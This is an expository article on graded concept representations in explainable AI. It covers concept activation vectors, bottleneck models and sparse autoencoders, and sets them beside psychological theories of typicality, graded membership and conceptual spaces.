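# Graded concept representations in explainable AI: how they are defined and tested

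## Concepts as explanations, and what a yes-or-no label leaves out

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine-learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. One part of the field describes a model through concepts, which are human-understandable properties or categories such as "striped" or "bird". Most of its methods start from examples that either have the concept or lack it. People, however, judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and they disagree about whether some items belong to a category at all. A graded concept applies to items by degree, and researchers have proposed several ways of extracting these degrees from a model or building them into one.

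A zoologist can easily classify a robin, a chicken and a penguin as birds and a bat as a mammal. A dataset with a yes-or-no label for "bird" would store these answers as 1, 1, 1 and 0. The labels don't record that the chicken barely flies, that the penguin swims, or that the bat has wings, as most birds do.

### Activations and concepts

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers of the layer before. In a middle layer of an image classifier, a photograph of a robin becomes a list of hundreds or thousands of activations. An engineer can record them all and still have no explanation, because the network's individual units (its neurons) do not correspond to single concepts that people have words for. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small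 language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A high activation on such a neuron does not show which of these was in the input.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) use two spaces to describe the difficulty of interpreting a model. The model's state is in a space whose axes are pixels and neurons, while people think in a space whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is a function from the first space to the second. It need not be perfect, and it will never cover every concept a person might have.

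Many explanation methods produce a heat map of the pixels that weighed most in a decision, which shows where the evidence was in the picture but not what the network took it for. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work up to July 2023, gives this limitation as the main reason for moving to concepts. A concept-based explanation describes a model's behaviour using attributes that people can understand. It may relate a concept to an output ("the beak counted towards *parrot*"), link a concept to a particular unit inside the network, or mark the part of an input where the concept appears. The survey also distinguishes methods applied to a trained model from models designed with concepts as an intermediate layer. It uses "concept" broadly, to include both attributes that people define in advance and clusters or typical examples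 that emerge from training, which people may name later.

### Three families of method

Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), which is used on models that are already trained. An analyst collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a second set of random pictures. Some of the original experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the concept examples. The analyst can then shift the activations of a zebra photograph slightly in the direction of the "striped" CAV and check whether the network's score for "zebra" rises. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photographs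 for which it rises. Even two random sets of pictures yield some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep only concepts whose scores differ consistently from one half.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has concepts built in from the start. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form. The first part of the model turns an input into one number per concept, and the second part computes the final answer from those numbers alone. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, then adding a training penalty for every unit that departs from the annotated concept. This design lets a person correct the model's concept values. If the model mistakes a blemish on a knee x-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can overwrite that value,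 and the predicted severity of the arthritis changes with it. On a task with 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, against 17.5% for a standard network, which is a modest loss of accuracy.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network trained on the activations of an existing model, without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. An encoder converts the activations into a longer list of units, called latents, only a few of which may be nonzero for any one input, and a decoder reconstructs the activations from that list. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, justify this design by noting that a collection of texts may span a great many concepts, while a single sentence contains few of them. Two 2023 papers brought the method to language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stressed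 that it needs only unlabelled activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a one-layer language model, and Anthropic's web summary of that paper, *Towards monosemanticity*, reports that a layer of 512 neurons became more than 4,000 latents. The latents still have to be named, usually by another language model that compares texts on which a latent is high with texts on which it is low and proposes a description.

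The families have fared differently since these founding papers. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 works on bottleneck models, of which 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Over 80% deal only with images. For sparse autoencoders, Peng and colleagues recount two large evaluations in which simple baselines detected named concepts better than the latents did, after which a team at Google DeepMind gave research on the method lower priority. Peng and colleagues think the method remains valuable for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to specify, and they note that results on named concepts have begun to improve.

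### Where the yes or no enters

For a concept activation vector (CAV), the yes-or-no label comes from sorting the training pictures into two sets, one of examples of the concept and one of other pictures. An analyst who wants a CAV for "bird" has to decide whether penguins go into the first set, and if they do, a penguin counts as much as a robin. Schwalbe (2022) reviewed more than thirty methods in *Concept Embedding Analysis* and found that binary labels were the most common format for concepts. The review also lists exceptions, including the regression concept vectors of Graziani and colleagues, which use training examples labeled with continuous values.

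Bottleneck models get their yes-or-no labels from annotated attributes. The standard benchmark is CUB, a set of 11,788 bird photographs. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), a single online worker labeled each photograph, marking 312 attributes as present or absent and rating the certainty of each mark from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy and smoothed them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow is given that label. Koh and colleagues kept 112 attributes, and most later work uses their version.

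The vote removes real differences between birds and between photographs, as well as noise. Males and females of one species can differ in plumage, but both get the majority's label. A crow photographed with its legs hidden is still labelled with the leg colour of its species. Saralajew and colleagues compared the voted labels with the original marks and found that they agreed on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% when they included only the marks of highest certainty, which suggests that hesitant annotators are not the main cause of the mismatch. A model that relied only on what each photograph shows could therefore not agree with the voted labels much more often than that. Yet the models of Koh and colleagues get only about 3% of the attributes wrong. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can be this accurate only if it infers attributes from the overall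 look of the species. A high value for "black wing" would then mean something closer to "this looks like a species that usually has black wings".

They also trained classifiers to name the species from the original present-or-absent marks alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%. Part of the gap may come from annotators' errors and part from cues to the species that no attribute covers. Saralajew and colleagues allow that image models may also pick up graded visual evidence that a binary mark cannot record. The 37.5% figure is therefore not a clean measure of what binary labels leave out.

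Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so the yes-or-no judgment comes in when people interpret the result. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a characteristic that "may or may not be present" in an input, and an interpretable latent as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The usual test is also yes-or-no. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) gave a language model the description of a latent, along with 50 passages on which the latent was active and 50 on which it was not, and had it sort the passages into the two groups. The passages came from all levels of activation, but the model could only answer "activating" or "not activating". A latent can pass such a test even if its strong activations don't mark better examples than its weak ones.

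### The number behind the label

All of these methods nevertheless compute a continuous quantity. A linear classifier places every input at some distance from its boundary, and Kim and colleagues ranked images by the similarity between their activations and a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The TCAV score also lies between 0 and 1, but it is the fraction of a class's photographs that react to a concept and gives no degree for any one of them. A bottleneck model for birds computes an unbounded score s for each attribute and uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>), to convert it into a value between 0 and 1. A latent can be weakly or strongly active.

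Many latents make sense to a reader only when they are strongly active. One latent in a small language model responded to explanatory comments in Python code over the upper seven tenths of its range and to a mixture of unrelated text below that. Quirke and colleagues therefore tried discarding the gradations by training versions whose latents could only be 0 or 1. The average latent became easier to describe, but the reconstruction of the activations got worse, and some latents now fired on more than half of all words and word fragments, with no discernible meaning. After an adjustment for how often each latent fires, the continuous versions did slightly better. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information in weak activations had moved elsewhere. If so, the gradations carry information, though not necessarily about the degree to which a concept applies.

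The meaning of a graded score depends heavily on the labels used in training. Suppose every training photograph of a penguin or a robin is labelled 1 for "bird". Training then penalises low scores for both in the same way, and a perfect fit would give both of them 1. If the finished model gives robins 0.98 and penguins 0.7, the gap did not come from a difference in their labels. It may reflect how few penguins were in the data, or how little they look like the other birds. The gap might still match people's sense of what a good example of a bird is, but only a comparison with people's judgements can establish that. In the x-ray task of Koh and colleagues, by contrast, radiologists assigned ordinal grades for the ten concepts, such as the narrowing of the joint space, so a middle value has a meaning from the outset.

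For "bird", a score of 0.7 on a photograph of a penguin has at least four readings:

- typicality: the penguin is a fairly good example of a bird, though not among the best;
- degree of membership: the penguin belongs to the category to the extent of 0.7;
- probability: the model puts the chance that the label is "bird" at 70%;
- intensity: the photograph has 0.7 of some measurable property, a reading that suits "red" or "large" far better than "bird".

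The probability that something is a bird can differ from how birdlike it is. A blurred photograph of a robin may warrant only a middling probability, even though a robin is a very typical bird. A zoologist who sees a sharp photograph of a bat will be certain that it is not a bird, yet people may find a bat more birdlike than a chair.

Recent general accounts leave open which of these readings applies. Most of the bottleneck models that Knab and colleagues reviewed use continuous scores, and the survey describes the middle values as capturing "uncertainty or partial presence", without separating the two. In its example, a room scores 0.6 for brightness and, mistakenly, 0.8 for a bed. The first score reads most naturally as an intensity and the second as a probability, though both are in the same layer. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable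 AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as any function that assigns each input a number from 0 to 1, with the values in between allowing "graded descriptions". The definition doesn't specify what the number means, and when they restate CAVs and the original bottleneck classifiers in these terms, the training labels are again 0 or 1.

Any method that claims to represent concepts by degree must therefore establish what the degree stands for and whether the degrees its model assigns to the robin, the chicken, the penguin and the bat match those people would assign. The second depends on the first, because people answer differently when asked how good an example of a bird a penguin is than when asked whether it is a bird.

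## What a degree can mean: typicality, membership, probability and intensity

### Four quantities and the cases that separate them

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, treats typicality mainly as a measure of similarity to the category's prototype, its central or best example. Degree of membership is 0 for clear non-members, 1 for clear members, and in between only for borderline cases. Some concepts, such as "bald", have many borderline cases, but "prime number" has none.

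Probability applies to a yes-or-no statement and depends on what an observer knows. Intensity requires a measurable property, such as a person's height or a note's pitch.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Usual scale | A penguin in plain view, as a "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | How good an example is it? | Ratings, often 1 to 7 | Well below a robin |
| Degree of membership | How far does it belong at all? | 0 to 1 | 1 |
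| Probability | How likely is it to belong, given what the observer knows? | 0 to 1 | About 1, but lower in fog |
| Intensity | How much of a property does it have? | Physical units, such as centimetres | None for "bird", though its height has one |

Typicality differs from membership: a penguin is an atypical bird, but it is fully a bird. Probability also differs from membership. A tossed coin hidden under someone's hand has a 0.5 probability of showing heads, but it is not half heads. Lifting the hand changes the probability to 0 or 1 without changing the coin. With a reddish-purple patch, people may hesitate to call it red even when they can see its colour clearly in good light, and looking longer won't help.

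Colour also separates intensity from typicality. If a painter keeps deepening a red, it becomes more intense but eventually turns maroon, which is a worse example of red. With other concepts, intensity and typicality rise together. Hampton's example is the word "high" for notes on a piano. Bass notes are clearly not high, notes around the middle become more likely to count as high as the pitch rises, and above some point everyone agrees that the notes are high. The last two keys are therefore both high to degree 1, though one has the higher pitch and is presumably the better example of a high note. A test that only ranks piano notes cannot distinguish typicality from intensity, but a test with reds can.

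### How people rate typicality

Much of the human evidence starts with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. In 1973 she had people rate how well six items from each of eight categories represented their idea or image of the category. The ratings predicted how long people took to verify sentences such as "A robin is a bird". Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, extended the ratings to ten categories, including birds, fruit, furniture and weapons, with 50 to 60 items in each. The 209 students in the analysis rated items on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one).

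Rosch's instructions to the students explained the task with colours and dogs. An orangish red may still be called "red", but it is a poorer example than a true red, and in this sense "some reds are redder than others". Similarly, a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese a less doggy one. Rosch also told the students to disregard their preferences, since someone may like a purplish red best and still see that it isn't a true red. "Redder" here means more typical, or closer to the best example. It could also mean more intensely red, so a rating question has to make clear which meaning applies.

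The average ratings were very stable. When Rosch split the students at random into two halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.97 or more in every category. The averages of students from the east and west coasts of the United States correlated at 0.92 or more. Because these correlations compare averages over large groups, two individual students may have agreed much less. Students agreed most about the best examples. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of them gave the best-rated item a 1. Researchers have since turned these ratings into a benchmark for language models.

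The bottom of the scale is harder to interpret. The instructions reserved a 7 for an item that fits the category very poorly "or is not a member at all", so a 7 for a bat would not show whether the student considered it a very poor example of a bird or not a bird at all. Rosch saw a related problem in her later experiments, which measured how hearing a category's name affected people's responses to good and poor examples. She checked separately whether the results arose only because people did not count the poor examples as members, and concluded that this was not the case.

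Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied what explains typicality ratings. They had people list the attributes of items and found that typical members share more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with other categories. For example, a robin flies, sings and perches, as many birds do, while a penguin does none of these.

Graded ratings do not establish that membership comes in degrees. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, found that people give graded ratings even for "odd number". A whole number is odd if dividing it by two leaves a remainder, and no number meets that condition better than another. Since people grade the members of a category that has an exact definition, their grading of birds or furniture cannot show whether those categories have one. Evidence about membership therefore has to come from asking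 people about membership.

"Grandmother" is a similar case from everyday language. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) points out that a woman is a grandmother if she is the mother of a parent, while white hair and a rocking chair only make her a more typical one. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, Hampton (2024) adds examples from law and science, where people write definitions deliberately to reduce vagueness. A London jury can convict someone of receiving stolen goods only if it finds that the accused possessed the property, that someone had stolen it earlier, and that the accused knew this. Most everyday nouns have no such list of conditions.

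### Disagreement at the boundary

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students to judge whether an item belonged to a category for 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in each of two sessions. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and gave the same answers in both sessions. On items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends as furniture, they disagreed with one another and often changed their answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

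Other categories have similar borderline cases. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes a study by Hampton in which people only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges. They also only just counted seaweed as a vegetable and only just excluded tomatoes. The judgements formed a continuum with no obvious break between members and non-members.

The second session helps to interpret the percentage of "yes" answers. Suppose that 60% of people say chess is a sport. Each person may be undecided, with a 60% chance of saying yes on any given day, or 60% may firmly believe that it is a sport and 40% that it is not. If everyone had firm beliefs, nobody would change their answer a few weeks later, but many of the Princeton students changed theirs. They still disagreed less with their own earlier answers than with each other's, so some of the disagreement reflects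 stable differences between people. Hampton therefore warns against reading the 60% directly as a degree of membership of 0.6.

People also recognise that some cases are borderline. In another study by Hampton, people could say that an item clearly belonged to a category, clearly did not, or was intermediate, and those who chose "intermediate" then picked a reason. Their reasons divided evenly among ignorance, ambiguous terms, and uncertainty about whether the question meant the category in a broad or a narrow sense. They cited ignorance mostly for biological categories such as birds and fruit. This suggests that people do not attribute all vagueness to gaps in their own knowledge.

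### The argument that typicality is not membership

Rosch described colours further from the best example as having a "decreasing degree of membership", so her account let the two quantities fall together. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected in 1997. Hampton sets out their main argument, which runs as follows:

1. Almost everyone classifies both robins and penguins as birds, so both have a degree of membership of 1.
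2. People judge robins to be more typical birds than penguins.
3. If typicality and degree of membership were the same quantity, items with equal membership would be equally typical.
4. Typicality and degree of membership are therefore different quantities.

Osherson and Smith concluded that different psychological processes produce judgements of typicality and membership. They supported this by arguing that typicality seems to have no maximum, while degree of membership stops at 1. A perfect red apple is a good example of an apple and a still better example of a red apple. If it is also round and shiny, it is an even better example of a round, shiny, red apple, and there is no limit to the adjectives one could add. Concepts such as "bully" are similar, since a nastier bully is a more typical one.

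Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee had reached a similar conclusion in 1995 through a logical argument. Their premise was that "he is tall and he is not tall" must be false of every man, including a man of borderline height. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965 to handle degrees of truth, fails this requirement because it gives "A and B" the lower of the two statements' truth values. If "he is tall" is true to degree 0.5, so is "he is not tall", and the contradiction is therefore also true to degree 0.5 instead of false.

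Kamp and Partee instead considered all the acceptable ways of drawing a sharp line through the borderline cases. Suppose that men between 170 and 180 cm are borderline. The line may fall at any height in that range. Wherever it falls, a man of 172 cm is on only one side, so "he is tall and he is not tall" is always false. His degree of membership in "tall" is the share of lines that put him among the tall, which is 0.2 if the lines are spread evenly over the range. This method extends what philosophers call supervaluation, and it gives degrees of membership without making contradictions half true. However, a clear member is a member wherever the line falls, so robins and penguins are both birds to degree 1, and the difference in typicality between them needs another explanation.

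### One similarity scale for both judgements

Hampton accepts that typicality and degree of membership are different quantities, but he denies that they must come from different processes. A teacher can use the same exam mark to award both a pass and a grade, so two students may both pass with different grades even though the teacher measured only one ability. The difference between the robin and penguin ratings therefore does not show that there are two processes. Nor does the difference in range, since e<sup>x</sup> grows without limit and e<sup>x</sup>/(1 + e<sup>x</sup>) never exceeds 1, yet both depend on x alone.

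He answers the apple example separately. The example compares one apple with a series of different, increasingly specific concepts, and any one of those concepts may still have a best possible example.

Hampton's objection to Kamp and Partee concerns the order of borderline cases. Heights come in an order, which rules out many ways of drawing the line for "tall". Fruits have no such built-in order, yet people accept tomatoes and avocados as fruit more often than pumpkins or olives, and Hampton sees no way to explain this except by similarity to the prototype. The supervaluation account would then depend on the same similarity that it had treated as a matter of typicality.

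In Hampton's own account, the threshold model, a person compares an item with the prototype and says "yes" if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The threshold shifts somewhat between people and between occasions, and so do their ideas of the item and of the category. For simplicity, suppose that typicality t equals similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that all the variation is in the threshold. If the thresholds follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with average θ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a "yes" is the share of thresholds that lie below t:

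P(yes) = Φ((t − θ)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The typicalities in the following table are invented, as are the values θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1.

| Animal | Typicality t | (t − θ)/σ | P(yes) for "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.90 | 4.0 | 0.99997 |
| Chicken | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.99 |
| Penguin | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Bat | 0.35 | −1.5 | 0.07 |

Typicality drops by 0.15 from the robin to the chicken and by another 0.15 from the chicken to the penguin. The probability of a "yes" drops by less than 0.01 in the first step and by about 0.15 in the second. The curve is almost flat far above the threshold, so items there can differ in typicality without differing noticeably in membership. Yes-or-no answers alone are therefore not enough to determine how typical a clear member is.

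The penguin's value of 0.84 illustrates the formula but is too low for real adults, who almost all call a penguin a bird. Thresholds that vary less would correct this. With σ = 0.03, the penguin's value rises to 0.9996 and the bat's falls to practically zero, though neither animal's typicality has changed.

Even then, the bell curve never reaches 0 or 1, so every difference in typicality implies some difference in membership. Hampton finds this hard to accept. Mountains may be more typical furniture than the smell of roses, since they are physical objects, but nobody would say that mountains are furniture to a tiny degree. He therefore also offers a curve with a lower limit L and an upper limit H. Membership M is 0 below L and 1 above H. Between the limits, M is 2[(t − L)/(H − L)]² in the lower half of the range and 1 − 2[(H − t)/(H − L)]² in the upper half. With L = 0.4 and H = 0.6, again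 invented values, the robin, the chicken and the penguin all have a membership of 1 and the bat has a membership of 0. An item with a typicality of 0.55 would have a membership of 0.875.

A single typicality scale can predict most of the variation in people's answers about category membership. In 1998 Hampton reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data on 482 items in 17 categories. With one adjustment for differences between the lists, a threshold curve based on typicality predicted about 86% of the variance in how often people said that an item belonged to a category. Easy cases, such as whether a car is an animal, raise any model's score, so he also examined the 324 items on which between 5% and 95% of people had said "yes". The correlation between predicted and actual answers was still 0.85. The fit was closest for birds and loosest for fish and animals.

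People accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than the typicality ratings predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. They seem to rely more on appearance when rating typicality and more on biological knowledge when deciding membership. In Hampton's 2024 account, people leave some of these decisions to experts, who say that bats are mammals and penguins are birds despite appearances. Other exceptions have less to do with membership. People gave unfamiliar animals low typicality ratings and gave orange juice a high rating as a fruit, presumably because they associate the two.

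Lance Rips offered a more direct challenge in 1989 with a story about a bird-like creature that hazardous chemicals turned into something like an insect. People judged the changed creature to be more similar to an insect and more typical of one, but more likely to be a bird. If typicality and membership lay on a single scale, they should also have judged it more likely to be an insect. Hampton criticises the design, partly because people rated typicality directly but judged membership as a likelihood, which suggests that facts are missing. He nonetheless accepts that such unusual cases may break the normal link between typicality and membership.

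A recent experiment suggests the same thing. In *Improving Category Learning through Graded Classification*, Mason and Kurtz (2025) taught students two invented categories of hexagons that differed in both brightness and size. Most students who learned from yes-or-no feedback ended up classifying by only one of these features, but their typicality ratings still reflected the other. For instance, students who sorted by brightness rated the larger members of the category of large, dark hexagons as more typical (a correlation of 0.52). For these students, a score that tracked classification would have missed part of what made a hexagon a good example of its category.

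Hampton can accommodate such results by assuming that people weigh attributes differently in the two tasks. Rips objected that a similarity model can fit any pattern of classification if its weights may change from task to task. The evidence supports a weaker claim than a single fixed scale, namely that typicality predicts membership well for most everyday items but less well where appearance and expert knowledge conflict.

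The meaning of the exact numbers is also unclear. Osherson and Smith asked what could justify a degree of membership of 0.85 rather than 0.91. Hampton concedes that no theory of measurement yet determines such values, but compares the situation to temperature before thermometers, when people could tell hotter from colder without measuring either. Until there is a way to measure membership, the order of two degrees is more trustworthy than the distance between them.

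### "A bat is a bird and not a bird"

If the invented probabilities in the table are taken as degrees of truth, "a bat is a bird" is true to degree 0.07 and "a bat is not a bird" to degree 0.93. In fuzzy logic, "and" takes the lower of the two values and "or" takes the higher. So "a bat is a bird and not a bird" is true to degree 0.07, although it looks like a contradiction, and "a bat is a bird or not a bird" is true to degree 0.93, although it looks certain. The nearer an item is to the boundary, the further these values are from the expected 0 and 1. Since the threshold model also yields degrees, Hampton has to explain how people can think in degrees and still reject contradictions. He proposes several explanations and leaves the choice between them to experiments.

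People may respond to the form of the sentence without consulting their idea of a bird. Anyone can tell that "every snorl is a snorl" is true without knowing what a snorl is. If so, they should answer quickly and accurately whatever the category. Hampton admits, however, that people miss other simple points of logic. Many agree that all sofas have backrests and then disagree that all uncomfortable handmade sofas do.

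A more developed explanation is based on single judgements. On any one occasion a person has one threshold, and the bat is either above it or below it. The probability that the bat is both is therefore 0, and the probability that it is one or the other is 1. The 0.07 describes how often different people, or the same people on different days, would say "yes". Hampton calls this psychological supervaluation, because single judgements replace the lines that Kamp and Partee draw. This account also explains why people reject "John is tall and James is not" when the two men are equally tall.

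On its own, though, this explanation does not account for the experience of hesitating. If people judge an item only by comparing it with a threshold, the comparison gives them no sign that the case was close. Hampton therefore suggests that a sense of vagueness comes from beliefs about language. People notice that other speakers would disagree, or that they might answer differently in another context.

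His remaining explanation is that the sentence is sometimes true, because the speaker moves between two senses and so does not contradict themselves. Someone who says that chess is both a sport and not a sport may be thinking first of world championships and then of family games. Or they may mean that chess is competitive, as sports are, but involves no physical exertion. "A bat is a bird and not a bird" could likewise mean that a bat flies like a bird but is a mammal.

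Experiments with less blatant combinations support the idea that people adjust concepts when combining them. Hampton had separate groups judge whether items such as a castle, a phone box or a tent were buildings, dwellings, or "buildings that are not dwellings", among other combinations. People often put items in the combined categories more readily than the judgements for the simple categories allowed. In another study, 60% of people counted mushrooms as vegetables and nobody counted them as fruit, yet everyone counted them as "fruits or vegetables". No logic that computes the combined answer from the two separate judgements would get 100% from 60% and 0%.

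### Scores as probabilities

Research on concept-based AI often takes a different starting point, in which membership itself has no degrees. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define a concept as a set of sentences together with a set of objects, where each set determines the other. The objects are all those of which every sentence is true, and the sentences are all those that are true of every object. For concept i, the variable C<sub>i</sub> is 1 if an object belongs to that set of objects and 0 if it does not. When membership is uncertain, the concept score for an object with features x is

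g<sub>i</sub>(x) = P(C<sub>i</sub> = 1 | X = x)

which is the probability that the object belongs, given its features. In an example of Barbiero and colleagues, an object has a score of 0.9 for "red", which means a 90% chance that it is red. They identify this definition with the usual notion of a concept in bottleneck models.

Defining a degree as a probability has two advantages. It avoids the problem with contradictions, because "red and not red" always has a probability of 0 and "red or not red" always has a probability of 1. It also makes the scores testable. If a model gives many objects a score of 0.9 for "red", about 90% of them should be red.

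A degree that gives the probability of membership cannot represent differences among clear members. Once a model is certain that the robin, the chicken and the penguin are birds, all three must score 1. Any remaining difference between their scores counts as an error or as leftover uncertainty, even if it exactly matches people's typicality ratings.

Borderline cases are also a problem for this definition. Suppose a model gives 0.7 for "red" to a ball in a dim photograph and also to an orange-red ball in bright daylight. A better photograph would settle the first case. In the second, every relevant fact about the colour is already visible, but the definition still requires the ball to be either in the set of red things or outside it. We therefore have to interpret the 0.7 as missing information about the ball, although the doubt is about whether the word "red" applies.

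Some philosophers would accept that consequence. Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have exact boundaries which nobody knows, so there is a precise height at which a man becomes tall. If he is right, a probability can fully describe borderline membership. Hampton finds little evidence for this view. He asks how the word "tall" could have become attached to one exact height, and whether Scots and New Zealanders would share it.

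A developer can avoid the dispute by making the score the probability of a different event, such as a randomly chosen English speaker calling the ball red. Whether the speaker would do so is a yes-or-no question even when the ball is a borderline case. The probability is P(yes) in the threshold model, and a developer could estimate it by asking many people, rather than one, about each ball. This score would capture disagreement over membership, but it would be the same for all clear members, so it would not measure typicality.

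Intensity needs a different kind of variable. Barbiero and colleagues note that their definition extends to concepts with other distributions, and suggest that "red intensity" may follow a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. This separates the amount of red from the uncertainty about it. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have an average of 0.7, but their standard deviations are about 0.14 and 0.05, so the first would suit a ball seen in poor light and the second a ball seen in good light. A developer could model typicality in the same way if the training data included people's ratings of how good an example each item is.

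## Graded concepts as regions in a space of similarities

### Degrees drawn over a measured attribute

The simplest way to represent a concept by degree is to draw a curve that shows how well each value of a measurable quantity fits the concept. For example, an analyst might classify everyone below 155 cm as fully short, everyone from 165 to 170 cm as fully medium and everyone above 180 cm as fully tall, with the degrees changing linearly from one range to the next. Between 170 and 180 cm, "medium" falls from 1 to 0 while "tall" rises from 0 to 1. A man of 172 cm is therefore medium to degree 0.8, tall to degree 0.2 and not short at all.

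Each curve defines a fuzzy set, a set that items can belong to by degree. At every height, the three degrees add up to 1. Some recent explanation methods use such sets as a fuzzy vocabulary, so that an explanation can refer to people of "medium" height instead of 172 cm. Readers can inspect the curves to see exactly what each word means.

These numbers are degrees of membership calculated from an intensity. They add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they don't measure uncertainty, because the man's height is known. They don't measure typicality either, since people of 185 and 200 cm are both tall to degree 1. The analyst also chooses the slopes. In Kamp and Partee's terms, choosing a straight slope means assuming that the acceptable dividing lines lie evenly across the range, which may be false. The method also needs an attribute from which to calculate membership, and no single measurement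 separates birds from other animals.

### Concepts as convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces represents items by many attributes at once. The axes of a conceptual space are called quality dimensions, and dimensions that belong together form a domain. For example, hue, saturation and brightness make up the colour domain, while pitch and volume belong to the sound domain. An item is a point in the space, and the distance between two points represents how dissimilar the items are.

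A concept is a region of the space. Gärdenfors's main hypothesis is that natural concepts, roughly those for which many languages have an everyday word, occupy convex regions. A region is convex if every point on the straight line between two of its points also belongs to it. For example, if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. "Red or green" is not convex, because the line from a red to a green passes through colours that are neither. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) summarise the reasons to expect convexity in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. A learner who has seen a few examples of a convex concept can infer that everything between them belongs to it, and speakers who have seen different examples can more easily agree on a shared meaning.

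A simple way to obtain convex regions is to give each concept one prototype and assign every item to the concept whose prototype is nearest. The points closer to one prototype than to another all lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two. Each concept's region consists of the points on its prototype's side of every such boundary, and a region formed this way is always convex.

The same space can therefore represent both membership and typicality. A robin and a penguin may both lie in the bird cell, with the robin closer to the prototype. Membership here also depends on rival concepts, unlike in Hampton's threshold model. A bat could be fairly close to the bird prototype and still count as a mammal because the mammal prototype is closer.

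### Degrees from many admissible prototypes

Nearest-prototype cells have sharp edges, so even a shade midway between blue and green must be classed as one or the other. Lieven Decock and Igor Douven's *What Is Graded Membership?* (2014) makes membership a matter of degree by replacing each single prototype with a small region, since a colour has many equally good examples. Choosing one point from each concept's prototype region yields one division of the space, and other choices yield slightly different divisions. An item's degree of membership in "blue" is the share of these divisions that put it in the blue cell.

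Suppose shades lie on a line from 0 to 10, with perfect blues from 0 to 2 and perfect greens from 8 to 10. The boundary is at 4 if we choose the blue at 0 and the green at 8, and at 6 if we choose 2 and 10. A shade at 3 is blue whatever we choose, so its degree is 1. A shade at 4.5 is blue unless the boundary falls below it. If all choices are equally likely, the boundary falls below 4.5 one time in eight, so the shade is blue to degree 0.875. The degree of "green" rises from 0 at 4 to 1 at 6 along an S-shaped curve with a lower and an upper limit, which is the shape Hampton offered as an alternative to the bell curve.

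Decock and Douven are in effect counting Kamp and Partee's acceptable lines, and the geometry determines where those lines can fall. Hampton's objection about fruits is somewhat weaker here, because distances in a similarity space restrict the lines even where items have no built-in order. But the account then relies on similarity, as he said it would have to. Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues tested it in *Measuring Graded Membership* (2017). They located people's typical blues and greens, calculated degrees of membership for the shades in between, and compared these with people's own judgements of those shades. The results supported the account. Colour is a favourable case, because researchers have mapped its similarities in detail, and no comparable map exists for furniture or vegetables.

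### Which curves count as graded concepts

Tull (2021), in *A Categorical Semantics of Fuzzy Concepts in Conceptual Spaces*, treats a graded concept as a function C that gives every point of the space a degree from 0 to 1, and works out what conditions C should meet. One condition, from Gärdenfors, is that an item between two others should fit the concept at least as well as the worse-fitting of the two. A function that meets this condition is called quasi-concave. If C is quasi-concave, the items that fit "red" to at least degree 0.7 form a convex set, and the same holds for any other degree. A graded concept is then a series of nested, non-graded convex regions, one for each minimum degree.

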